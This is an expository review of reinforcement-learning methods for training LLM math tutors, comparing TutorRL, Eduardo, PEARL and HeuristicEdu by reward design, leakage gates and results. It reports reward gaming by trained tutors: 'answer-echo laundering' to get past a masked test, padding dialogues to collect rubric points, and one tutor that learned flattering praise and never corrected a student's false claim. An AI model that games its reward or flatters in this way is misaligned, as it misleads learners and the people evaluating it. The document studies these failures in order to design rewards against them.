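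Planning therefore lets the tutor work on the problem without showing the student the solution, and a teacher or developer can read the plan afterwards. The measured effect of planning was mixed.

| Version | Gain in solve rate (points) | Leakage | Ped-RM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.5, with planning | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard, λ = 1.0, with planning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |

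Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement. Ped-RM scores rose in both cases, but so did leakage. The gain in solve rate increased in one case and decreased in the other. Their reward gave the tutor up to 0.5 for putting its plans between the correct markers, regardless of how good the plans were.

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, rewarded the plan itself. They kept TutorRL's reward with λ at 0.75 and added 0.3 × (r_think − 0.6), where r_think is a model judge's score for the plan, from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 1 adds 0.12 to the reward, about as much as one more correct solution out of eight. They also gave some tutors an instruction based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, and look back.

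Rewarding the plan hardly changed the gain or the leakage with an ordinary instruction. With Polya's steps, it raised the gain from 27.5 to 29.4 points and cut the share of replies that leaked the answer from 21.4% to 17.2%. Lee and colleagues credit planning itself with raising the gain from 12 points to 28, but their comparison can't separate planning from a change of model, because the tutor without planning was Qwen2.5-7B and the tutor with planning was a newer model built for reasoning.

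They also tested larger models that had no tutor training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved a gain of 29 points with an ordinary tutoring instruction and 34 points with Polya's steps, with no leaks in either case. If that holds up, much of the trade-off in TutorRL's results comes from the limits of a small model, and a sufficiently capable tutor can help this student without giving away answers. These results call for caution because GPT-4o-mini, a small model, judged the leaks and accepted only about half of GPT-5.2's replies as helpful. It is also odd that a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro gained only one point with the ordinary instruction despite leaking in 39% of its replies.

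### One student model, tested on the tutored problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained with a single student model, only on mathematics, and did not test the tutor with real students. The student model, Llama, makes mathematical mistakes, but its instruction makes it unusually cooperative. Nothing prompts it to demand the answer, lose interest or leave, so the tutor never learns to handle students who do. Training also requires problems with one numerical answer, which excludes proofs, essays and most work in other subjects.

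The team also recognizes that a better test of learning would come later and use different problems. On the tutored problem, a student who has read that the jacket cost 100 francs only has to copy the price. Asked for the original price of a book that costs 60 francs after a 25% discount, the same student may add 25% of 60 and answer 75 francs instead of 80. The reward is the same for this student as for one who has understood percentages, so only the penalty discourages the tutor from giving away the answer.

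## Eduardo: testing the simulated student on a new problem without the tutor's words

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues argue that TutorRL needs a carefully balanced penalty because its student can still read any answer the tutor has stated when it takes the test. Macina and Sachan had both worked on TutorRL. With Kapur, they changed how they measured learning instead of looking for a better penalty, and used the resulting reward to train Eduardo, a family of tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

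The simulated student is tested on a problem it hasn't seen, without access to the tutor's words, and the tutor loses reward for giving away the solution even if the student does well. Much of the rest of the setup, including the frozen Llama student, comes from TutorRL, but here the student always speaks first and the tutor gets up to 11 replies instead of about eight.

### The same method with other numbers

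A near-transfer problem needs the same method as the tutored one but has different numbers or a different story. After a lesson on the jacket, the student might get the problem about the book that costs 60 francs after a 25% discount, where remembering "100" won't help.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, rewrote the Big-Math problems this way. It then solved each new version in a fresh conversation without seeing the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues kept the version only if the two answers matched. This check catches careless errors but could miss a mistake that Gemini makes consistently. The student model then tried each problem 16 times. The team rejected new versions that the student solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. The published set has 8,671 pairs, with average solve rates of about 29%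 for the originals and 28% for the new versions.

Some pairs of problems are very similar. In one, the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. A student who has the steps for the first can follow them for the second without understanding why they work, so the test is much better at detecting a copied answer than a copied procedure.

### Only the student's messages survive

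Before the test, the training program replaces every tutor message with the placeholder "(hidden)". The student model then writes 16 solutions to the new problem, seeing only its own side of the conversation. Because the student model is frozen, its own messages are all it can carry over from the lesson.

If the tutor explains the jacket problem and the student replies, "Thanks, that makes sense," the notes contain nothing useful for the book problem. If the tutor instead asks what 96 francs would be after 20% off, the student might write, "76.80, so 96 is wrong. The 20% came off the original price, so 80 must be 80% of it." That last sentence stays in the notes after the tutor's words are masked, and it applies directly to the new problem.

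A tutor can get around the mask by telling the student how to solve a problem and having the student repeat the explanation. If the tutor gives the calculation and the student writes, "I see, 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100", the notes now contain a pattern the student can follow for 60 ÷ 0.75. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and called it "answer-echo laundering".

The mask also commits the training to one answer to the assistance dilemma, because the tutor gets no credit for an explanation unless the student puts some of it in writing. This is close to Chi and Wylie's view of passive learning. But a real beginner can remember a good worked example without restating it, as Clark, Kirschner and Sweller would point out.

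### Two gates

The third condition takes the form of two pass-or-fail checks, which Macina and colleagues call gates. A conversation fails the leakage gate if the tutor does any of the following:

- states the final answer before the student has written it, even inside a question
- names the key method or formula before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the whole solution, so that only arithmetic or repetition remains

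The question about 80 divided by 0.8 fails on the last point, but asking what 96 francs would be after the discount passes. A worked example with a different problem also passes, so the tutor can still do some of the explicit teaching that a beginner may need.

The correctness gate fails a tutor that says something false, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed at the end. It also fails a tutor that gives garbled replies, never engages with the problem, or tries to have the student recite its words. The rule against recitation targets answer-echo laundering. Unlike TutorRL's judge, the judge here receives the correct answer, so it should catch errors like the one in TutorRL's calculator conversation.

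Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. A noisy judge is therefore less likely to reject a good conversation than under TutorRL's rule, which requires all four verdicts to be positive. If each vote had an independent 90% chance of accepting a good conversation, about 94% of them would pass both gates, compared with 66% under TutorRL's rule.

### The reward in numbers

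The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. If p_pre is the student's solve rate on the new problem before the conversation and p_post the rate afterwards, then

Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) if p_post is higher than p_pre

Δ = p_post − p_pre otherwise

Suppose the student solves the book problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson on the jacket and in 8 of 16 afterwards. The solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the gain is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 also gives 0.33, because it closes a third of the gap to a perfect score. Losses are not scaled, because the same division would turn a small drop from 0.90 to 0.80 into a loss of 1.

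The full reward is

R = Δ × γ if the conversation passes both gates and Δ is above 0

R = Δ if it passes both gates and Δ is 0 or below

R = −0.2 if it fails either gate

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the reward for long-winded tutors. Each reply has a budget of 150 visible tokens (words or parts of words) and 512 tokens of private thinking. A reply of t tokens with budget T keeps its full value up to T, and beyond that keeps the fraction 1 / (1 + ((t − T)/T)²). A 300-token lecture therefore keeps half. The program averages these fractions in proportion to each reply's length, so that a tutor can't hide a lecture among many short replies, and multiplies the averages for visible and private text. If the tutor in the jacket lesson writes one reply of 300 tokens and two of 50, with little thinking, γ is 0.625 and the reward falls from 0.33 to 0.21.

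Here are four possible lessons on the jacket, with invented solve rates and every reply within its budget:

| Lesson | Solve rate on the book problem afterwards | Gain | Reward without gates | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor guides, student writes out the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tutor gives the calculation, student repeats it | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Tutor gives the answer, student says thanks | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
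| Tutor guides but confuses the student | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Without the gates, the first two lessons earn the same, so training has no reason to prefer guiding.

TutorRL's "hard" version already used a fixed penalty for every failed conversation. Macina and colleagues argue that their penalty needs no careful balancing, because telling no longer raises the gain above what guiding can achieve. They used −0.2 for all four model sizes, which supports the argument, but they report no results for any other value.

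### What each condition changes

To separate the effects of the conditions, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4B tutor three times, leaving out one condition each time. They tested every version on 494 held-out problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and used Ped-RM to score single replies to MathDial conversations.

| 4B tutor | Gain on the new problem | Leakage | Empty replies | Ped-RM win rate over human teachers |
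|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 17% | 70% | 30% |
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 4% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 3% | 65% |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 4% | 56% |
| Without the mask | 0.24 | 13% | 27% | 65% |

The learning gain is nearly identical in all four trained versions. The tutor without gates gives the solution away twice as often as the full version, yet its students do about equally well on the new problem. Macina and colleagues conclude that a reward for learning gain can't by itself distinguish teaching from giving the solution away. Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words masked makes giving the solution away unnecessary, but the tutor has no incentive to stop unless the reward also penalizes it.

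Near transfer also matters for leakage. When the masked student retried the original problem, leakage rose to 47% even with the gates in place. A student who has written "100 francs" in its own messages can copy that answer, so any leak the judge misses earns the tutor a high reward.

The 13% without the mask is unreliable, though it looks like the best result. This version often used up its token limit on private thinking, so 27% of its replies reached the student blank and couldn't leak anything, and 40% of its conversations hit the overall length limit and stopped early. The untrained model's 17% has the same problem, since 70% of its replies were blank.

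The simulated student can improve with very little tutoring. It gained 0.10 with that untrained model, even though most of the tutor's messages were blank. Some of the improvement probably comes from the student's extra attempts at the original problem, which stay in its notes. Macina and colleagues also found that some tutors in development got credit for this unaided gain while saying nothing useful. A comparison with a tutor that only asked "What is the next step?" would have shown how much of the 0.25 comes from good guidance.

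The tutor still gave away the full recipe in 31% of conversations, despite a gate meant to prevent this. The training judge may have failed to flag leaks that Gemini later flagged, or the 4B model may have been too weak to guide students without giving the recipe away.

Each version was trained once, at one model size. The differences in leakage are large compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but that uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. TutorRL's leakage moved eight points in the wrong direction between neighboring penalties. The gates' 30-point effect is probably real, but the ranking of the conditions by win rate is less certain. On Eedi, a second collection of tutoring dialogues, the version without gates did slightly better than the full recipe (74% vs. 72%).

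### Results from 4B to 27B

Macina and colleagues used the same training settings for all four models. A typical run had 100 steps of 256 conversations each and took 10 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, not counting the machines that ran the student and the judge.

| Model | Gain on the new problem | Leakage | Win rate on MathDial | Win rate on Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | 17%, unreliable | 30% | 39% |
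| Eduardo-4B | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 23%, unreliable | 38% | 57% |
| Eduardo-9B | 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 98% | 70% | 66% |
| Eduardo-14B | 0.21 | 32% | 71% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.22 | 9% | 82% | 84% |
| Eduardo-27B | 0.29 | 9% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% | 75% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 7% | 78% | 75% |

The two smallest models improved most on the Ped-RM tests, though part of the 4B model's progress in full conversations came from finishing its thinking in time to reply. The 14B model leaked much less after training but barely improved otherwise. Its high leak rate at the start made training hard. If 98% of its conversations leaked, only about three in ten groups of 16 would contain at least one conversation that passed the leakage gate. In the others, every reward would be −0.2, so the tutor would have nothing to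 learn from.

The 27B model was already a good tutor. Training raised its gain and its MathDial win rate, left leakage at 9%, and slightly lowered its win rate on Eedi. Eduardo-27B has a higher Ped-RM win rate than either Gemini model on both datasets. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro rated whole conversations for teaching quality on a scale from 1 to 5, it gave Eduardo-27B 4.50, Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.68 and itself 4.75. Its rating of itself deserves little weight. Ped-RM is biased toward Eduardo, because it favors responses phrased as probing questions and Eduardo asks many of them. On MathTutorBench's measures of understanding students and teaching, Eduardo-27B averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80, so it is fair to call them close.

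Eduardo-27B also tends to prolong conversations. It ended only 53% of them itself and averaged 9.5 replies, compared with 82% and 7 replies for the untrained model. The token budgets apply to each reply, so extra turns aren't penalized, and each one gives the student another chance to write something useful for the test. A real student who already understands the problem might find the extra turns tiresome.

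### Why TutorRL leaks so much more here

In Macina and colleagues' test, TutorRL-7B leaked in 83% of conversations and Qwen2.5-7B, its starting point, in 93%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29% for Qwen2.5-7B with the same parameters and apparently the same pool of test problems, so the difference must come from the test.

The most important change is probably the definition of a leak. The earlier judge mainly flagged whole solutions and allowed gradual explanations. Under the new gate's rules, a single question that names the key method too early is a failure, and the published account suggests that the test used the same rules. The judge also changed, from Gemma3-27B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini was given the correct answer, as the training judge was, it could recognize that answer wherever it appeared.

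Longer conversations give a tutor more chances to leak, but they can't explain much of the increase. If every reply had the same independent chance of leaking, a rate of 29% over eight replies would become 38% over 11.

The opening of the conversation may matter more. Half of the earlier conversations started with the student's attempted solution. In the new test, the student opens with "initial thoughts or questions". Under the rules, a question such as "How do I do this?" doesn't count as an attempt, so a tutor who responds to it by naming a method has already failed.

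The new instructions may put the older models at a further disadvantage. They tell the tutor to use its private thinking to find the student's mistake and choose a teaching move. Neither TutorRL-7B nor Qwen2.5-7B has private thinking, so they may have written some of that reasoning in their visible replies. TutorRL-7B was also trained with a different, shorter instruction.

Nobody has published a comparison in which both judges score the same conversations, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the difference. The 83% also can't be matched to a specific earlier result, because leakage for the versions in the paper ranged from 3% to 90%, and eth-nlped's page for the released model doesn't give the penalty used to train it. A separate study, *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), found leakage rates for TutorRL-7B from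 17% to 83%, depending on how the simulated student pressed for the answer.

The new rules are strict but not impossible to follow, since Eduardo-27B and both Gemini models leaked in under 10% of conversations. TutorRL's training still lowered leakage here by ten points, more than chance in the choice of problems would explain. It did not improve transfer, since TutorRL-7B's students gained 0.13 on the new problem and Qwen2.5-7B's gained 0.14, although TutorRL-7B was slightly ahead on the original problem, 0.22 to 0.18. This fits the objection to same-problem tests, but the differences are too small to prove it.

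### When to help and when to push

Low leakage doesn't show that a tutor gives the right amount of help. TutorMoments, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in August 2026, addresses the amount of help more directly. Zhang, Ross and colleagues collected 462 transcripts of real one-to-one sessions with American students in grades 2 to 7 (*When Help is Unhelpful*, 2026). Experienced mathematics teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the task easier to approach or pushed for rigor, for example by asking the student to justify a correct answer.

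A language model takes over as tutor at one of these moments and writes three replies, with a simulated student responding in between. A second model then scores the tutor. The scaffolding score is the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor supports the student without helping too much. The rigor score is the share of rigor moments in which the tutor pushes the student without helping too much. The last score is the share of all moments in which the tutor avoids helping too much.

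Zhang and colleagues used two prompts. The plain one tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The other, which Macina and colleagues call evaluation-aware, is in effect the scoring rubric. It explains the trade-off between support and rigor and warns against both over-helping and missing chances to challenge the student. Macina and colleagues ran both prompts on 100 moments.

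| Tutor | Scaffolding, plain → rubric | Rigor, plain → rubric | Avoids over-helping, plain → rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| Eduardo-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |

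With the plain prompt, Eduardo-27B is the best overall, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on scaffolding and over-helping and just behind Claude on rigor. If half of the 100 moments called for rigor, as in the original benchmark, Claude's lead is about two moments. With the rubric, all three commercial models score well above Eduardo on rigor and also over-help less.

Giving the untrained Qwen3.8-27B the rubric helped about as much as training did. With the rubric, it scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.81, compared with Eduardo's 0.96, 0.44 and 0.76 under the plain prompt. Someone who can write a detailed prompt may get most of the benefit without RL. But Eduardo behaves this way without needing the rubric, and it thinks less before replying. With the plain prompt, it used about 155 tokens of private thinking per turn, compared with 369 to 970 for the others. Students have to wait during that thinking,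 and in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than ten seconds per reply with the longer prompt.

Macina and colleagues' scores are much higher than those in the original study, where Claude Opus 4.8 with the plain prompt got 0.62 for scaffolding, 0.21 for rigor and 0.46 for avoiding over-helping. The original study used 520 moments, a different simulated student and a Claude model as the scorer, while Macina and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score. When Zhang and colleagues compared several scorers with teachers' judgments, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 68% of the cases in which at least one teacher saw over-helping, while two other Gemini models caught 36% and 42%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is similarly lenient, it would inflate all three scores, because over-helping counts against a tutor in each of them. This would affect the comparison between tutors less than the absolute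 scores. Rigor is the least certain score, since even Claude recognized only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers saw.

### The moves that Eduardo learned

TutorMoments also sorts what a tutor does into 13 kinds of move. With the plain prompt, training changed the 27B model's mix considerably.

| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
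| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Affirmations and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates explain the first two rows, because a conversation fails if the tutor explains too early or gives the answer. But a tutor could also pass the gates with hints or analogies, so they don't explain why requests for justification rose. The mask is a good explanation for that rise, because a student who has to say why a step works puts reusable reasoning into its own messages, which are all it can read during the test.

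In one published comparison, the student has to decide whether the arithmetic sequence is Katie's, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles. Eduardo asks for the key difference between them, and the student explains that one adds while the other multiplies. Before training, the model gives that explanation itself and tells the student to tick option B, and the student replies that it was pretty simple.

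Macina and colleagues describe these changes as discoveries because neither the reward nor the prompt names a teaching move. But the training prompt comes close, since it tells the tutor that students remember best what they "put into their own words" and that students should choose the method and the next step. The tutor may have learned through RL that asking for justification increased its reward, but the prompt already encouraged this kind of teaching.

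Prompting Eduardo with the rubric raises its rigor score but hardly changes which moves it makes. Macina and colleagues take this as a sign that training has made good tutoring the model's default. They add that, of the models tested without the rubric, Eduardo has the mix of moves closest to that of commercial models with it. That may not be a good target, because Zhang and colleagues criticize the rubric-prompted models for relying on a narrow set of moves. A model that hardly responds to a rubric may also be harder for teachers to adjust, and Google wanted LearnLM to give them that flexibility.

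Eduardo never assigned independent work in this test. In Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), human tutors were much more likely than the prompted models to step back and let students work alone. A tutor eventually has to remove its scaffolding and see what the student can do. But each training conversation covers one problem and ends with a test that the tutor doesn't see, so Eduardo gets no reward for stepping back during the lesson. It asks a useful question at nearly every step without ever finding out whether the student still needs it.

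Encouragement was rare before training and stayed rare, because the simulated student is a frozen Llama model whose solve rate doesn't depend on praise. Rewarding the tutor for stepping back would require training conversations that span several problems, with the tutor giving less help on each successive one. A developer who wanted to reward encouragement would need a simulated student that gives up without it, or a reward that scores the tutor's manner directly.

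## PEARL: rewarding the quality of guidance with eight separate scores

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated student that can get frustrated or wander off topic, and a judge that scores how the tutor teaches, including its emotional support. The reward doesn't include a test of what the student can do afterwards.

The tutor starts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It is trained first with SFT on 193,000 samples from conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger open model, tutored the simulated student, and then with RL on its own conversations.

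### A student with tracked knowledge

TutorRL and Eduardo used a student model that fails at many of the problems. PEARL's student runs on the same Qwen model as the tutor and could probably solve most of them, so the simulator has to specify what the student doesn't know.

A language model first lists the pieces of knowledge a problem requires. For the jacket problem, the pieces might be that a percentage is always a percentage of something, that the shop took 20% off the original price, and that dividing by 0.8 reverses the discount. Fixed rules specify which pieces depend on each other piece. The simulator then assigns the student a level of mastery for each piece and updates it after every exchange.

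The student also has a profile with five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express ideas, and attention. Before each message, the simulator chooses what the student will do, such as attempting a step, asking for help or changing the subject. It then writes the message and revises it to fit that choice. Chang and colleagues invent these profiles, while another project, StudentSim, models individual students.

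To test the simulator, the team took 1,000 points in real tutoring conversations and showed experts the real student's reply beside a simulated one. The experts picked out the real reply 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated students from MathDial and SocraticLM were only slightly easier to tell from real ones, at 63.3% and 65.3%. PEARL's student differed more clearly in its range of behavior, showing frustration or disengagement in 2.9% of its turns, while the other two never did.

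### Eight scores, and when an explanation counts as a leak

After each conversation, the judge gives the tutor eight scores.

| Score | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct mathematics and correct feedback |
| Leakage control | No answer or key step given too early |
| Completeness | All necessary steps covered, mistakes addressed, correct answer reached |
| Cognitive load | Short, clear and relevant messages |
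| Socratic guidance | Questions that leave the student doing most of the work |
| Metacognition | Prompts to find mistakes and explain reasoning, and a summary of the method at the end |
| Adaptivity | A new approach when the student is stuck, and questions at the right level |
| Emotional support | An encouraging tone that treats mistakes as chances to learn |

The judge is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 803,000 examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro supplied the scores in these examples, with a written reason for each. The judge's input includes the conversation, the correct solution, and the student's profile. If the tutor stops before finishing the lesson, all eight scores drop to zero.

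A tutor loses points on the leakage score for giving the answer or a decisive step before the student has had a fair chance to reason, and for giving hints so specific that the student only has to confirm them. The tutor may explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck or asks for an explanation.

A flat ban, such as Eduardo's rule against stating the final answer first, has no such exception. Suppose the student in the jacket example has tried 96, 95 and 98 francs, found that none gives 80 after the discount, and has no other ideas. Under a flat ban, the tutor must keep asking questions or switch to a different example. PEARL's rule allows the tutor to explain that 80 francs is 80% of the original price and work out the answer with the student. This is closer to what MathDial's teachers did.

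The flexible rule is harder to apply consistently, because the judge has to decide how many attempts are enough. A tutor might learn to ask two superficial questions and then explain everything.

One of the team's examples shows how close guidance can come to giving the solution. A student simplifying an expression reaches √7 + 6x√7 and wrongly combines the terms into 7x√7. The tutor restates the correct expression, points out that both terms share the factor √7, and asks the student to factor it out. Chang and colleagues present this as Socratic guidance, but the tutor has chosen the method and left the student one step.

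### Why the scores are not simply averaged

Like TutorRL, PEARL compares eight conversations about the same problem. Simply averaging each conversation's eight scores into one reward would mean that the scores that vary most determine which conversations count as good.

Suppose a group has four conversations and two scores. Leakage control varies widely, while metacognition varies little.

| Conversation | Leakage control | Metacognition | Advantage from the averaged score | Advantage from separate normalization |
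|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |

PEARL normalizes each score separately, as TutorRL does with its single reward, and then averages the results, so leakage control and metacognition have equal influence. If it averaged the scores first, leakage control would determine whether a conversation gets a positive or negative advantage, and metacognition would only adjust the size.

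Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia developed this kind of separate normalization in *GDPO* and tested it on tool use, mathematics and programming. They identified another problem with combined rewards. Suppose a model writes two replies, and each can pass or fail two checks. If one reply fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or two, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. With separate normalization, passing both gives twice the advantage of passing one.

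Normalizing each score separately exaggerates trivial differences, as in TutorRL, but now on all eight scores. If seven conversations score 0.9 for emotional support and one scores 0.7, the lower one gets an advantage of −2.65 on that score. Averaging over all eight scores reduces the effect to about −0.33, but a small, arbitrary difference in how the judge scores tone can still affect training.

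### Rounding and the turn penalty

PEARL reduces this noise by rounding. Each of the eight scores is the mean of one or more narrower criteria, and the program rounds that mean to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Any mean between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, becomes 0.7. Rounding removes small differences within a band but enlarges small differences across a boundary, since 0.59 becomes 0.5 and 0.61 becomes 0.7.

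The program then reduces the scores of long conversations:

penalized score = ℓ + (r − ℓ) × 0.98^(N − N_min)

where r is the rounded score, ℓ is the bottom of its band, N is the number of turns, and N_min is the number of turns in the shortest completed conversation in the group. For the mean of 0.62, r is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.6. If the conversation has five more turns than the shortest one, the score becomes

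0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.690

The penalty cannot lower a score below the bottom of its band, so a long conversation still scores higher than a short one from a lower band.

Normalization enlarges the effect of even a 0.01 loss. Suppose all eight conversations fall in the same accuracy band, and four of them have five extra turns. Their accuracy scores differ only in the penalty, so the short conversations get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Length therefore matters most when the judge's quality ratings are about the same.

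### What each part added

Chang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and scored each version with PEARL's own judge, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Average of eight scores | Leakage control | Metacognition | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 81.5 | 75.9 | 57.9 | 6.8 |
| RL without separate normalization | 88.6 | 74.1 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
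| With separate normalization | 91.0 | 84.7 | 92.4 | 16.4 |
| With rounding | 92.1 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 15.0 |
| With the turn penalty | 92.9 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

RL first raised the metacognition score by 33 points, while leakage control slipped slightly. Normalizing the scores separately then raised leakage control by more than ten points without lowering metacognition. One would expect this if some scores had been crowding out others.

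RL also more than doubled the length of the dialogues, from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, close to the limit of 20. Most of the eight scores reward the tutor for doing something, such as asking for an explanation or offering encouragement, and each extra round gives it another chance to do so. The rubric did not penalize long dialogues made of short messages. Eduardo had the same tendency, but PEARL's turn penalty cut the dialogues to 6.9 rounds and the average score still rose. Socratic guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 and adaptivity from 93.9 to 90.7, so the extra rounds had improved these scores only slightly.

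### How PEARL compares with other tutors

The ablation mostly measures how well each version scores with the judge used to train it. Chang and colleagues therefore also had Gemini 3.1 Pro score complete dialogues, and asked experienced teachers to compare pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor produced which dialogue. The last column of the table below counts a tie as half a win.

| Tutor | Average from PEARL's judge | Average from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leakage control from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
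|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | 76.5 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, its base | 79.6 | 69.1 | 41.1 | 66% |
| MuduoLLM-14B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 80% |
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | 51.9 | 47.1 | 22.1 | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 41% |

PEARL improves on its base model in all three evaluations. The teachers' judgment is the strongest evidence of this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't fully independent of a judge trained on Gemini 3 Pro's labels. PEARL also clearly beats MuduoLLM and InnoSpark, two open models built for education.

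PEARL's ranking against the commercial models depends on the judge. Its own judge rates it above GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers rate GPT-5.1 higher, so some of PEARL's high score probably reflects what its judge rewards rather than better teaching. GPT-5.1 leaked far more in Gemini 3.1 Pro's evaluation, yet the teachers still preferred it, so leakage evidently wasn't decisive for them.

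The team checked the judge separately on 300 pairs of dialogues that two teachers had compared. The judge agreed with the teachers on 82% of pairs, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 78% and Gemini 3 Flash at 77%. Ped-RM agreed on 51%, about the same as guessing, though it was designed to score single replies. When the two dialogues were close in quality, the PEARL judge's agreement with the teachers fell to 69%. RL depends heavily on such close comparisons because it compares eight attempts by the same tutor at the same problem.

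### HeuristicEdu and the "Hey Chat" experiment

Two smaller projects also rewarded a tutor's manner, with much simpler scores. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children called HeuristicEdu. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 797 dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from a platform that children use in 14 schools, and then used RL with the reward

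R = α × R_cog + β × R_eng − γ × R_dir

R_cog compares the level of thinking in the tutor's reply with that in the child's question. A language model rates each on a six-step scale from remembering to creating, and the program divides the difference by five. R_eng scores features such as analogies and rhetorical questions, which tended to precede a follow-up question on the platform. R_dir is the share of a problem's key terms, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor used before the child did. The three weights are α, β and γ.

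The test had 30 questions, with up to four rounds of conversation each. The tutor succeeded if it never used a key term and the simulated child stated the concept.

| Version | Tutor used a key term | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 9 of 30 |
| After SFT | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 15 of 30 |
| RL with the leakage penalty (γ = 0.2) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 13 of 30 |
| RL without it (γ = 0) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 19 of 30 |

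The evidence is too weak to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the leakage penalty is harmful during training because it conflicts with the reward for engagement. The two RL versions differ by three questions on leakage and six on success, which could easily be chance. In TutorRL's much larger test, a penalty removed most of the leakage.

Keywords are also a crude way to detect a leak. A tutor that says "plants use light to make their own food" passes, even though it has explained photosynthesis without naming it. A tutor fails if it names the process after the child has correctly described it, although introducing the term at that point is ordinary teaching.

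The other experiment is in an appendix to *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), a paper about choosing the order of topics in a long lesson. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL, using a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge gave each conversation one point for each of five qualities from Google's arena study, and the total was the reward. The qualities were managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner.

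The tutor learned to begin almost every message by praising the student and repeating what they had just said. In one conversation, a student claims that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle. The tutor calls this "a great insight", repeats the claim, and asks whether the theorem applies to right triangles, but never says that the claim is wrong. None of the five points depended on accuracy, which PEARL scores separately.

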